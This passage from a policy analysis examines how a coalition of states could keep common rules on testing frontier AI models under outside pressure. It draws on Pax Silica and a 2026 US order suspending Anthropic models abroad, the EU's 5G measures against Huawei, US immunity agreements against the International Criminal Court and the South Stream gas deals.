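In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission gave economic reasons for signing. It wanted more resilient supply chains, better coordination with allies and new opportunities for European business. It also tied the decision to the EU's "tech sovereignty", for which it had just proposed a second Chips Act. The notice does not mention the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

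The AI Act goes further than anything the Call's signatories promise. It already obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Brussels Report noted that the EU was looking to adapt the act after complaints that it burdened innovation, while a further phase of its obligations was due in August. Membership of Pax Silica cannot have caused the Commission's proposal to postpone some of the act's duties, because the Commission made it in November 2025, a few weeks before the group existed. European companies also wanted the delay. American complaints about EU regulation predate both the proposal and the group, and may have influenced the proposal.

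A better test will be whether the EU enforces the duties on frontier models. If it stopped asking American developers for evaluations, and an official record showed that the policy working group had discussed the subject, the case that hollowing out had occurred would be strong.

Some Dutch officials and companies feared that Pax Silica would further limit exports to China by ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that a fragmented Europe is easier for the United States to manage, and that Europe weakens its own bargaining position by lacking a coherent semiconductor policy. The Commission's signature gives the EU a voice in the group, but Germany, Greece, Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands each have their own, so Washington can still choose whom to talk to.

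### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its latest models, for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", according to The National. On that wording, access depended on citizenship, so the order covered a British researcher in California as well as a user in Beijing. The wording made no exception for allies, and neither The National nor Fortune (2026) mentions an exemption for any government, including the founding members of Pax Silica.

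The suspension may have gone further than the order. Fortune reported that Anthropic's two models "were suspended entirely for several weeks" to comply with export controls before access returned. If "entirely" means for everyone, American customers lost access too. The likely reason is that a company can usually tell which country a customer is logging in from, but does not know the citizenship of every employee who uses a business account. Switching the models off for everybody would have been the only sure way to comply at short notice.

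Anthropic said the department had cited a risk that somebody could compromise the models and that they could fall into the wrong hands. It also said it had tuned them carefully to reduce misuse. The administration had other reasons to be hard on Anthropic. The company had refused to remove protections on its technology, and Trump had called it "woke" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

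That quarrel is probably not the whole explanation, because OpenAI had similar trouble. According to Fortune, officials made it delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide the model into restricted tiers. Fortune described the administration's approach over those two months as having few rules and little transparency.

### What membership bought

Only weeks after the order, the 35 governments endorsed the statement on AI opportunity in Washington. Six months earlier, the founding members had agreed to try to give trusted partners access to frontier models. As far as the reported terms show, those members now had no better access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 than non-members.

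A State Department representative told The National that "ensuring American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies are not mutually exclusive", and that Pax Silica was built on that understanding. Helberg did not respond to questions about Anthropic, but said the United States was managing the release of its most advanced models carefully so that "friends and partners around the world" would not suffer attacks or other unintended harm.

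The texts support them up to a point. In the founding declaration, the signatories also recognise the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technologies from undue access. But the same passage is about enforcing their "respective policies", which implies that each government decides for itself what to protect, whereas in June the American government decided for users everywhere.

Washington had stopped the use of a model because of its risks, which is in effect what the Call's signatories want governments to be able to do. It acted under its own law and judgment, and it did not have to show other countries the evidence. Helberg's contrast between opportunity and restriction therefore does not describe American policy very well. The administration restricts frontier models when it sees a danger to American security, but it objects when foreign governments, or an institution in which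 they have votes, would make the decision.

The order also exposed a weakness in the safety coalition's plans. An order covering every foreign national would bar Norwegian or Singaporean evaluators from a model just when American officials thought it most dangerous, even if its developer had promised them access under the Paris call. Even Britain's position is unclear. Its ministers cite early access, but that does not show whether the AI Security Institute could use Mythos 5 during the suspension.

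A state cannot avoid such an order by hosting the data centres itself. Even if Abu Dhabi owns the buildings and buys the chips, an American developer barred from serving foreign nationals cannot serve Emirati ministries from there.

### How governments responded

Governments kept signing on after the suspension, which is the clearest evidence of how they viewed it. The EU and Germany joined Pax Silica that same month, and Italy followed on 31 July. The number of states behind the AI opportunity statement rose from 35 to 54 by the autumn. Six of the nine partners that signed in San Francisco in November were founding members whose citizens the June order had nonetheless covered.

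The EU's decision to join Pax Silica is weaker evidence of confidence than it looks. The EU had deliberated for months, so it had probably decided before the suspension order. Joining required no sacrifice, and a government alarmed by the suspension had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the country that could repeat it.

The suspension made access deals with American developers less valuable to other governments. No contract with Anthropic could have kept the models available, and a second American supplier was an uncertain fallback because Washington was also restricting GPT-5.6. Good relations with Washington became more valuable, because American officials now decided who could use the strongest models and when. A state could reasonably conclude that it should concede less for a company's promise of access and more for the American government's favour. That would be worse for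 a safety coalition than deals with the companies, which have been friendlier to international oversight than the administration has.

A state could also look for models that Washington cannot switch off. A ministry that had a weaker European or Canadian model ready could have kept working during the suspension, which is a good argument for some duplication of technology between countries. Helberg has argued against "digital sovereignty" on the ground that such duplication would waste money, as Brussels Report noted. The Emirati investment in Mistral's data centres, Canada's support for Cohere and proposals for middle powers to develop a model together all fit the case for duplication. But the Emirati and Canadian governments had other motives, and neither has publicly presented its spending as a response to the order.

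States in both groups could together ask Washington to exempt designated public evaluators from any future order of this kind, so that a government's testers keep access to a model even when its ministries and companies lose it. The working group on security and resilience would be an obvious place to raise the request. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have the same interest, although they have not signed the Call. The exemption would be a small concession for the United States, since these states are its closest allies and the evaluators would be few. If Washington refused, the partners would learn that a seat in the group is worth little when access to a model is in dispute.

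## Huawei in Europe and Malaysia: Chinese suppliers and common rules

European governments tried to agree on how to treat one foreign technology supplier well before anyone proposed joint controls on frontier AI. Since January 2020, EU members have shared recommendations for protecting their 5G mobile networks. They name no company, but the governments' main worry was Huawei and another Chinese equipment maker, ZTE. Each government could still let its operators buy from either company, and many did.

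### What the 5G toolbox recommended

In March 2019 the European Parliament warned that suppliers from outside the EU might pose a security risk because of the laws of their home countries, and national leaders asked for a common approach. National cybersecurity authorities then worked out a response with the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Their response, the NIS Cooperation Group's *Cybersecurity of 5G networks* (2020), known as the 5G toolbox, lists eight strategic measures and eleven technical ones.

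Under the most contested measure, a state assesses each supplier's risk and keeps high-risk suppliers out of sensitive parts of the network, such as its core and management systems. The state considers how well the supplier makes its products, whether it can keep delivering them, and how likely a foreign government is to interfere with it. Technical tests cannot show how likely interference is, because a government could order a company to misuse equipment that had passed every inspection. Another measure encourages operators to buy from several suppliers.

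All of this was advice. The group wrote, "Individual Member States will decide on the suitability of the measure". According to the European Court of Auditors' *5G roll-out in the EU*, the Commission chose recommendations over law because it treated 5G mainly as a matter of national security, which the EU treaties leave to the member states. The auditors thought the Commission could have acted differently, since the EU had already passed a binding law on network security under its power to regulate the single market.

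But that law had taken more than three years to adopt, whereas the toolbox was ready about nine months after national leaders asked for a common approach. Even the toolbox came too late for some operators, which had already chosen their suppliers. Most operators signed their 5G contracts in 2020 and 2021, before a binding law that took three years could have been adopted.

### How many states applied it

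Counts of the states that complied vary by source and by what each source counted. The auditors collected the early figures, the European Commission's *Commission announces next steps on cybersecurity of 5G networks* gives those for 2023, and Cullen International's *National frameworks for high risk suppliers in Europe* (2026) has the most recent survey.

| Date | Who counted | What the EU states had done | Number of 27 |
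|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Commission | Assessed suppliers and restricted high-risk ones | 14 |
| December 2020 | BEREC, the body of EU telecoms regulators | Put such restrictions in place | 9 |
| October 2021 | Auditors, from Commission data | Passed a law that allows exclusion | 13 |
| June 2023 | Member states and Commission | Adopted or begun preparing legal powers | 24 |
| June 2023 | Member states and Commission | Used those powers to restrict suppliers | 10 |
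| March 2026 | Cullen International | Set up a national framework | 23 |

The drop from 14 to nine within five months probably reflects different definitions, since there is no sign that five governments lifted their restrictions. The auditors found the public information contradictory and incomplete. Governments often made the real decisions in administrative orders or commercial talks that they did not publish, so member states could not easily find out what the others were doing.

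Many more states acquired powers than used them. In June 2023 the Commission said it was "strongly concerned" about certain suppliers (European Commission's *Implementation of the 5G cybersecurity Toolbox* (2023)). Mondaq's *From Cybersecurity To Supply Chain Sovereignty In CSA2* estimates that fewer than half the member states ever acted on the recommendations, but raises the question of whether this shows a design failure or that governments judged their own risks differently.

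That question matters for deciding which governments defected. A government that assessed Huawei and found the risk acceptable had followed the toolbox's recommendations, even if its neighbours disagreed. It is harder to defend a government that never set up a way of assessing suppliers. In October 2020 national leaders had jointly called on every state to make full use of the toolbox and apply the relevant restrictions, according to the NIS Cooperation Group's second progress report (2023).

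### Hungary and Spain

Hungary is the clearest case of a commitment that was not carried out. By September 2021 it had not restricted any 5G supplier, and it had declined to join the Clean Network, an American programme to limit Chinese equipment in core networks. In March 2026 Hungary, Bulgaria and Greece still had no framework, and Croatia had only proposed one. Sweden, by contrast, barred Chinese equipment from new central functions in October 2020 as a condition of its 5G auction, and required operators to remove existing equipment by the start of 2025.

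The other members had few ways to put pressure on Hungary. The toolbox has no penalties, and the Commission's strongest means of pressure, EU money, was only partly effective. The Commission could exclude suppliers open to foreign interference from programmes it runs itself, such as research grants. But EU law set no cybersecurity condition for the regional funds that the Commission manages jointly with governments, so it could only encourage states to refer to the toolbox. The auditors found two regional-fund projects and one research project in Spain, all chosen before the toolbox existed, using Chinese 5G equipment that Sweden later banned.

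In July 2025 Spanish media reported that Spain's interior ministry had awarded contracts worth about €12 million for Huawei equipment to store recordings from court-ordered wiretaps. The government defended the choice as secure. The Commission warned of dependence on a high-risk supplier but could not cancel the contracts. In response to the contracts, the Republican chairs of the two intelligence committees in the US Congress asked the director of national intelligence to review what the United States shares with Spain.

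At the end of August, Spain cancelled a different contract, worth about €10 million, for Huawei equipment in the network that connects its universities and research centres, citing strategic autonomy. The American request may have contributed, since it came only weeks earlier and Washington can withhold intelligence. But the government kept defending the wiretap contracts that had caused the complaint.

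Unlike the third signature in the earlier example of five states, a national contract with Huawei did not undo the common position for everyone. Sweden's ban still protected Swedish networks, whatever Hungary bought. The harm to other states was less direct, because data crosses borders and an operator that may buy from any supplier has an advantage over one that may not. The auditors noted that the Commission had never assessed either effect.

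### The proposal to make restrictions binding

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace advice with law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said, "It didn't work on a voluntary basis" (De La Feld (2026), in *Critical infrastructure*). *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (European Commission, 2026), or CSA2, covers much more than 5G, including data centres, cloud services and social media platforms (Armangau, 2026), so a government's deal for Chinese AI servers could come under it.

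Under the proposal, EU-wide assessments would first identify the risks in a supply chain. The Commission could then designate a country as a cybersecurity concern and list suppliers controlled by that country, its companies or its nationals. CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* explains that designation would depend mostly on non-technical criteria, such as laws on reporting software flaws to the state early and a lack of legal remedies. Listed suppliers would lose access to public contracts and EU funding, and mobile operators would have 36 months to remove the suppliers' equipment from key parts of the network.

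National governments then weakened the plan in stages. In May 2026 they raised doubts about whether the EU had the power to do this (Jones Day, *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence*, 2026). By July many wanted more national control over decisions on suppliers and countries (Tar, *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control*, 2026). In September they proposed a more flexible deadline that would account for the level of risk and the available alternatives (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*).

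In late November EU governments removed from the draft law the power to designate countries. The EU could still ban individual suppliers, but it would have to make the case against each one (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). At the start of December governments had yet to agree a final text with the European Parliament, where a Dutch liberal member called the retreat unacceptable. If the rest of the law survives, the EU will still have a stricter rule than the toolbox.

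### Objections on cost and national powers

Estimates of the cost of removal differ by a factor of more than a hundred, largely because they measure different things. The auditors cited one study that put the cost of replacing upgradable equipment bought from Chinese suppliers since 2016 at about €3 billion, and another estimating that restricting one key 5G supplier would require €24 billion in extra investment over ten years. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the Chinese chamber of commerce to the EU claimed that replacing Chinese suppliers across 18 critical sectors would cost €367.8 billion. That figure deserves the most suspicion because the chamber represents the companies that would lose the business.

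Operators would bear much of the cost, because EU rules on state aid generally stop governments from compensating companies for obeying the law. The chief executives of 17 European operators warned that removing Chinese equipment could drain the money meant for 5G and 6G networks (Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026)). The source for this warning is another Chinese state newspaper, but the operators do have a real stake in the matter, since Chinese suppliers' 4G equipment served 286 million EU customers, or 64% of the population, at the end of 2019.

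The Chinese authorities complained that the draft broke world trade rules and intruded on the member states' responsibility for their own security, according to Clubic's *L'UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber*. Some European governments also made the argument about national responsibility for security. An outside power that wants to deal with members one at a time can argue for their autonomy, and some members will agree for reasons of their own.

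China also threatened to respond with "necessary measures" if the law took effect. In comments on the draft, the Netherlands wrote that the EU should consider possible retaliation, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΕΕ: Τελικά η Κίνα δεν απειλεί την κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026) reports, drawing on Politico. This is unusually good evidence for the effect of a threat, because there is both a public warning and a government's written reason for caution, but it does not show that the threat was decisive. Governments had been defending their national powers since the spring, and the EU presumably did not want to spoil the agreement it had just reached with China on limiting imports of electric cars.

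A binding law would have solved the problem of members contracting separately, but it would not have protected them against retaliation. Retaliation seldom affects all members equally, and a state that sells a lot to China could expect larger losses than one that sells little. The draft law had no widely reported plan to share such losses.

### Malaysia's one-day announcement

Malaysia reversed itself much faster. On 19 May 2025 its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said in a speech that the country would be the first to run servers with Huawei's Ascend AI chips on a national scale. It would install 3,000 units by 2026, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek would make a model available. A day later her office retracted the remarks about Huawei without giving a reason, Bloomberg reported. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. The trade ministry then described the scheme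 as a private company's project that the government had neither developed nor endorsed.

The US Commerce Department had already warned on 13 May, the day it announced the end of the Biden-era country tiers, that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American export controls. It later softened the wording. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, responded to the Malaysian news by writing that "the full Chinese stack is here". Malaysia was negotiating with the United States over tariffs at the time, and its growing data-centre industry relied on American chips.

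No public record shows an American official asking Malaysia to withdraw the announcement. The deputy minister may have presented a company's plan as national policy, and her colleagues may have corrected her. Even so, the warning of 13 May would explain why they corrected her within a day. In July 2025 Malaysia went further and began requiring permits to export American AI chips, which addressed Washington's concern that some were reaching China.

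Malaysia had promised no other state anything about frontier AI, so it did not defect. As with G42's break from Huawei in the UAE, American pressure seems to have influenced the choice of supplier, but there is no sign that it affected any rule on testing models.

### What China offers governments

China's most widely available AI offer is its open-weight models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other developers publish the models' numerical parameters, so anyone can download them and run the models on their own computers. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a standard software licence that allows almost any use, including commercial use and modification. A ministry can adopt R1 without speaking to the company or to the Chinese government.

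Chinese companies also sell cloud services and data-centre equipment abroad. These deals resemble the American ones, and governments rarely publish the contracts. The third part of the offer is diplomatic. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, and presented it as a way to share the benefits of AI more widely, especially with developing countries. Two of the organization's members, Singapore and Kazakhstan, have also signed the Call.

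None of the published terms requires a government to give up a testing rule. This is strong evidence that the models come without such a condition, because the licence is the whole agreement, but it is weak evidence about data centres, because so few of the contracts are public. China's response to CSA2 suggests that pressure is more likely to come as threats against governments that shut out Chinese companies, whatever those governments signed when they bought from them. Beijing would have less to object to if a safety coalition tested every developer's models in the same way and did not single out a country.

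The models reflect some Chinese policy. Chinese rules require AI services offered to the public to respect the state's limits on political content, and DeepSeek's models avoid subjects such as Taiwan or repeat official positions on them. A government with skilled engineers can retrain a downloaded model to change this, but other governments will probably use it unchanged.

### Dependence on a free model

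A free open-weight model creates much less dependence than a hosted service. When the US government forced Anthropic to suspend two models abroad in June 2026, foreign users could do nothing. Nobody can suspend a copy that a ministry already stores on its own servers, and the developer cannot raise the price or demand a political favour for continued access. But if the ministry uses the model through DeepSeek's online service, it is as exposed as any other hosted customer, and DeepSeek also receives its data.

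European industry groups made a similar distinction in their letter on CSA2. InfoCom's *Κλαδικοί φορείς ζητούν αξιολόγηση κινδύνου πριν από αποκλεισμούς προμηθευτών* (2026) reports that they want restrictions based on a supplier's identity to apply only to components that the supplier can still access, update or influence after installation. Such restrictions could apply to a 5G base station that receives its maker's software updates, but not to a downloaded model that runs offline. The groups also warned that excluding open models by country of origin could leave Europe dependent on a few proprietary models from outside the EU. They have an interest in cheap technology, but the warning is sound if the alternative is a hosted American model.

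The ministry still depends on others for chips, and either Washington or Huawei may control the supply. It also needs new versions, since its current model will fall behind, and the developer can stop publishing its best work at any time. If it did, the ministry would keep its old model and lose only the improvements, which would give it time to find another supplier.

Free open-weight models give coalition members a better fallback when an American company offers poor terms, and evaluators can test them without the developer's permission. But they undermine the coalition's strongest remedy, which is ordering a company to withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, because copies of an open-weight model stay wherever people have saved them. Testing would have to come before publication, and for most of these models only China could compel that.

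## The US immunity agreements against the International Criminal Court

In 2002 the United States deliberately tried to weaken a joint commitment, whereas any harm Huawei did to Europe's common position on 5G was a by-product of trying to sell equipment. The United States objected to the new International Criminal Court, so it asked governments one at a time to promise not to hand over Americans to it.

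The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals accused of war crimes and other grave abuses. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, took effect on 1 July 2002. The court can try citizens of a country that never joined if the alleged crime took place on a member's territory. The United States had voted against the treaty because prosecutors might charge American soldiers over what it considered a legitimate use of force, or American officials for carrying out foreign policy. But the court has no police and depends on its members to make arrests, so a government that refuses to surrender a suspect can stop a case.

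### An exception in the treaty

The American campaign relied on a clause in the treaty itself, Article 98(2), which Georgetown Law Library's *International Criminal Court* reproduces. Under this clause, the court may not ask a state to surrender somebody if the surrender would break an agreement requiring the consent of the "sending state". The term comes from agreements on stationing troops abroad, which often leave soldiers under the legal authority of the country that sent them.

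The agreements that Washington proposed protected many people besides soldiers. The one with Senegal, which Dietz cites, covers every US national, including those the government did not send abroad, such as tourists. It also covers current and former officials, soldiers and contractors of the US government, whatever their nationality. The agreement with Mongolia covers only US nationals and current or former military personnel. Some agreements were reciprocal, but none obliged the United States to investigate the people it protected, according to Aguirrezabal Quijera (2003), in *The United States' Isolated Struggle against the ICC*.

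Supporters of the policy compared the agreements to ordinary troop agreements and said they were consistent with Article 98. The EU held that the American text broke the Rome Statute. In 2010 the Congressional Research Service's *The International Criminal Court (ICC)* still described a vigorous debate over when such agreements override a request from the court.

A member state that signed an immunity agreement remained in the court and could still surrender anyone the agreement did not cover. In the EU's view, such a state had broken the members' joint position, while the United States saw it as using an exception that every member had accepted. The Paris call is open to a similar dispute because it refers to safety standards set by each country's own authorities.

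### The threat to military aid

President George W. Bush signed the American Servicemembers' Protection Act a month after the court came into existence. The act limited American support for the court and authorised the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free certain Americans and allies held by the court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy Regarding the International Criminal Court* (2006). The clause on freeing detainees caused the most controversy in Europe.

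The clause on military aid mattered more for the bilateral campaign. From 1 July 2003, it barred US military aid to members of the court that had not signed an agreement. The act exempted NATO members and "major non-NATO allies", and the president could waive the ban in the national interest. In late 2004 Congress added the Nethercutt Amendment, which also stopped some economic aid to members without an agreement, with similar exemptions.

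In July 2003 Washington cut off military aid to 35 countries, including some in the Baltic region and eastern Europe, according to Statewatch's *USA deliberately undermining the International Criminal Court*. The Congressional Research Service's *Article 98 Agreements and Sanctions on U.S. Foreign Aid to Latin America* (2007) reports that twelve members of the court in Latin America and the Caribbean faced cuts. In the last year before the ban, they received $4.65 million for military training, which paid for 771 officers and officials. A year later only Bolivia, which had a temporary waiver, still took part in the training. The twelve also lost $4.4 million in grants for military equipment and services in 2005 and $3 million in 2006.

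The economic aid at risk was larger than the military aid. Countries that later came under the Nethercutt restrictions had received at least $42.6 million in economic aid in 2004, including $11.4 million for Mexico and $10.5 million for Ecuador. These sums are still small for a national budget, but the military cuts were severe for Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru.

### Who signed and who refused

In June 2003 the State Department named 38 governments that had signed immunity agreements and said several others had asked not to be identified (Scoop's *State Department Lists Countries Who Have Signed Article 98 Agreements*). By 16 July it counted more than 55. The number grew quickly around the 1 July deadline, though some of the increase may come from governments that had signed earlier in secret.

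Later that year Statewatch counted 70 signatories, 50 of them among the court's roughly 90 supporters. Angola became the hundredth signatory in May 2005, and the State Department publicly announced no more after that. According to Cotton in the African Human Rights Law Journal, there were reportedly still 100 signatories by May 2007, and 54 governments had publicly refused to sign.

These totals overstate how many agreements were in effect. Human Rights Watch's *US Bilateral Immunity Agreements* (June 2003) found that most signatories had not ratified theirs, so those agreements were not in force. A government that signs but does not ratify can satisfy Washington for a while without changing its legal duties to the court.

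In March 2007, the Congressional Research Service listed the status of 32 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, so the court's members can be compared with non-members in the same region.

| Agreement with the United States | Members of the court | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 9 | 4 |
| Signed but not ratified | 1 | 1 |
| None | 12 | 5 |
| Total | 22 | 10 |

Ten of the court's 22 members in the region (45%) had signed immunity agreements, as had five of the ten non-members (50%). Only members could lose US aid by refusing, so one would expect them to sign more often. They did not, which suggests that membership made governments more reluctant to sign. However, 32 countries in one region are too few to prove this, and richer countries could more easily do without the aid.

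### Why members refused at a cost

In the earlier example of five states, a state signs for a token sum if its refusal would not save the coalition. No single member of the court could save or destroy it by signing or refusing a US agreement, so the model predicts that nearly all members would sign. But dozens refused, and many of those lost aid.

Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, used the US campaign to study what governments do when keeping a commitment starts to hurt their interests. Political scientists had long disagreed about whether treaties change how states behave. A treaty may only screen states, attracting those that would have complied anyway, or it may constrain them to comply even when they would now prefer not to. The two usually look the same from outside. The campaign helped to tell them apart because the United States approached both members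 and non-members after the court existed, and gave members a new reason to break their promise.

Kelley's sources included interviews, governance data and a chronological archive of each country's position, kept by a coalition of non-governmental organisations. She found that American power and the threat of military sanctions explained only part of the pattern of signatures. Many of the governments that refused to sign emphasised the court's moral value, and those with a strong rule of law at home emphasised the importance of keeping their commitment. She concluded that treaties constrain states as well as attract those already inclined to comply, and that what states want depends partly on moral norms.

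A government's stated reasons for refusing are imperfect evidence, since principle makes a better public explanation than the aid not being worth much. Countries with a strong rule of law also tend to be richer, so they may have refused because they needed the aid less. The statements still carry some weight because they match conduct that put aid at risk. Mexico ratified the Rome Statute in October 2005, knowing it might lose American aid, and a government spokesman said it would support the court "whatever the cost".

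Nooruddin and Lockwood Payton (2010) studied the same campaign as a case of economic sanctions and asked why some members gave in. The success of sanctions is hard to measure because studies of imposed sanctions leave out the threats that worked. The court campaign reduces this problem because Washington approached every country, so researchers can compare those that gave in with those that did not.

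Washington promised to keep some signatures secret. Kelley cites a report that Botswana's government denied signing for days before admitting it. Governments evidently expected criticism from other members or their own citizens, and secrecy let them avoid it. In the economic model, public offers help the buyer because each state can see the others giving in. But some of the states that signed wanted secrecy, which suggests that the other members' disapproval mattered to them somewhat.

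### Common terms for EU members

Washington approached EU members and candidates for membership in the summer of 2002. In a letter to the EU's foreign ministers, Human Rights Watch (2002) described "intense pressure" on both groups. On 30 September the ministers agreed on a common response, which did not forbid separate agreements. It allowed members to sign if the agreements met certain conditions, listed in Agence Europe's *Member States may sign bilateral agreements with US subject to strict criteria* (2002):

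- A member had to take existing agreements with the United States into account before considering a new one.
- The agreement had to guarantee that people beyond the court's reach would face trial at home.
- Any exemption could cover only people whom a state had "sent".

The American draft met neither of the last two conditions. In effect the EU had set minimum terms that Washington was unwilling to accept. The ministers also noted that members would keep them informed of new developments and asked Washington to waive the aid law for EU members and associated countries, according to a copy of their conclusions published by the human-rights organisation Equipo Nizkor.

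Human Rights Watch (2002) called the conditions "vague benchmarks" and accused the EU of failing to take a firm position. The coalition of non-governmental organisations that supported the court was more pleased, and its convenor, William Pace, said that the EU had reinforced its rejection of the American agreements (Scoop's *EU Council Rejects US "Article 98" Agreements*). By June 2003, nine months later, every EU member had refused to sign, which supported Pace's view.

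This was not a hard test for most EU members, because they belonged to NATO and the American law exempted NATO countries, so they risked no aid by refusing. They did risk their relations with Washington, but that harm would have been more diffuse, and they faced the risk together.

### Romania between two alliances

Romania faced a harder choice because it wanted to join both the EU and NATO, and it hoped NATO would invite it at a summit that November. On 1 August 2002 it became one of the first countries to sign an immunity agreement, in a ceremony with John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control. The European Commission called this "a bad political signal", though diplomats said it need not affect Romania's EU membership talks (Mail & Guardian's *European Union regrets US deal undermining ICC* (2002)).

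On 12 August the Commission's president, Romano Prodi, said that candidate countries should wait until the EU had considered the matter. The State Department called this "inappropriate" the next day, according to *U.S. Continues to Seek Article 98 Agreements on ICC* (2002). Washington thus objected to the coordination itself, as well as to its likely result.

In September Romania's foreign minister, Mircea Geoană, assured the EU's enlargement commissioner that his country would not ratify the agreement while talks between the EU and the United States continued (Agence Europe, *Agreement with United States will not be ratified before end of talks*, 2002). Analysts told RFE/RL (2002) that Romania was trying to repair relations with the EU without damaging its relations with the United States before the summit. The State Department still listed Romania as a signatory the following June.

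A government can sign a separate deal and then keep it from having effect, just as it can with a coalition commitment. Romania signed an immunity agreement with the United States but delayed ratifying it to satisfy the EU. The delay mattered more than the signature, because the agreement could not bind Romania until it was ratified. The EU achieved this without a formal penalty. Romania badly wanted to join, and the EU did not need to say that membership depended on the court.

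EU candidates that refused outright lost US aid in the cuts of July 2003. The EU's request for waivers evidently did not protect all of them, and there is no sign that the EU replaced the money.

### The American retreat

The aid ban also hurt the United States. Far fewer Latin American military personnel trained there, and the restrictions on economic aid made it harder for American programmes on democracy and the rule of law to work with governments in the Andes. By early 2006 the administration was divided. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice conceded that punishing important military allies might be "sort of the same as shooting ourselves in the foot". The Defense Department, especially its command responsible for Latin America, opposed the restrictions on military aid, while the State Department's bureau for political-military affairs reportedly wanted to keep them.

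Congress and the president then eased the sanctions. A defence law that Bush signed on 17 October 2006 ended the ban on military training. On 28 November he waived the economic restrictions on that year's funds for 14 countries, including Mexico, Ecuador and Peru. Restrictions on grants for military equipment were still in place in March 2007, when some members of Congress wanted to end all the sanctions and others wanted to keep some as an incentive to sign an immunity agreement. None of the twelve Latin American and Caribbean members had to sign one in return for this relief.

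### What slowed the court

The court kept gaining members during the campaign. It had 89 at the end of April 2003 (Wiharta, *The International Criminal Court*), 104 by March 2007 and 110 three years later.

Signing also did not stop governments from working with the court. Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were both on the American list of signatories by June 2003, and two of the court's first three investigations concerned those countries. In October 2005 the court issued its first arrest warrants, for five people in connection with northern Uganda. The United States itself allowed the UN Security Council to refer the atrocities in Darfur, Sudan, to the prosecutor in March 2005.

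The court's clearest practical difficulty was arresting suspects. By its eleventh year it had charged thirty people, and nine were still at large, according to a comment on the legal debating site ICC Forum. The nine included Joseph Kony, the Ugandan rebel leader, and Omar al-Bashir, the president of Sudan. Neither man was American, so the immunity agreements gave members no reason to shelter them. Reluctance or inability to arrest powerful suspects explains the missing arrests better than the agreements do.

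The agreements may have had an effect that a list of warrants would not show. They would matter only when the court wanted custody of an American, and a prosecutor who expected member states to refuse might not open such a case at all.

### How far the parallel with AI goes

The court campaign resembles the pressure on a safety coalition. A powerful outsider asked members one by one for exemptions, which they could grant without leaving the court. The differences between the two cases mostly make the AI coalition's position harder.

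Exempting Americans still left the court with many cases to pursue, because most of its suspects came from elsewhere. A testing rule that exempted American developers would leave out many of the companies that build frontier models. Far fewer agreements could therefore make the testing rule useless than would have been needed to do the same to the court, especially if the signatories were countries that host the data centres or have the best evaluators.

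Washington could threaten only some of the court's members with the loss of military aid, and several of those could manage without it, whereas nearly every government wants advanced chips or access to the strongest models. The 2002 law also exempted NATO allies, so the court had a group of rich members with little to lose under it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic made no such exception, even for the founding members of Pax Silica. NATO membership would not protect Norway and Finland if Washington restricted models again.

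Kelley's findings on commitment also apply less to the Call, because the governments that spoke of keeping their word had ratified a treaty. The Call's signatories promised little and can exempt a company without breaking any law. A member that required independent testing by law would be closer to Mexico's position, since its ministers could tell Washington that the courts and parliament would not allow an exception.

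The American retreat is the more encouraging precedent, because Washington eased the sanctions when its own armed forces complained of losing contacts abroad. A government that withheld chips or models from a group of safety-minded states would likewise hurt its own companies, which would lose sales, and some buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers. But such complaints took about three years to change American policy towards the court's members, and a ministry that relies on a suspended model cannot wait that long.

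## European Union limits on separate gas and vaccine contracts

The conditions the EU set in 2002 for immunity agreements were political, and no court could enforce them. In two later cases, the EU legally bound its members. Rules adopted in 2012 and tightened in 2017 require governments to show the European Commission their energy agreements with countries outside the EU. In 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, all 27 members promised not to negotiate separately for vaccines that the Commission was buying for the group.

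### South Stream

In the early 2010s Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, planned a pipeline called South Stream under the Black Sea to Bulgaria and on to Austria. It would have bypassed Ukraine, which then carried much of the EU's gas supply. To prepare for it, Russia signed a separate agreement with each government. EurActiv's *Oettinger takes lead in legal spat with Russia over South Stream* lists six EU members that signed (Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece, Hungary and Slovenia), plus Serbia, which belongs to the EU-backed Energy Community.

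Agreements of this kind often set the terms for later commercial contracts, so a supplier can use them to avoid rules it dislikes. EU energy law bars a gas producer from also controlling the pipes that carry its gas. Pipeline owners must let competitors use their pipes, and a regulator independent of the government oversees the charges. Gazprom stood to gain if the governments along the route promised it other terms. Each promise would have exempted one company from a common rule, much like the separate deals in the earlier example of five states.

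In early December 2013 Klaus-Dieter Borchardt, the Commission's director for energy markets, told the European Parliament that none of the South Stream agreements complied with EU law and that the states would have to renegotiate them from scratch (IENE, *South Stream Bilateral Deals Breach EU Law, Commission Says*, 2013). A Commission spokeswoman quoted by RFE/RL said only that the Commission had "advised" the states to renegotiate. *South Stream pipeline quarrels* (Rujević, 2013) notes that the states had already signed when the Commission stepped in.

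A week later, energy ministers from the seven countries let the EU's energy commissioner, Günther Oettinger, lead talks with Russia on their behalf, but each country had already given Russia what it wanted.

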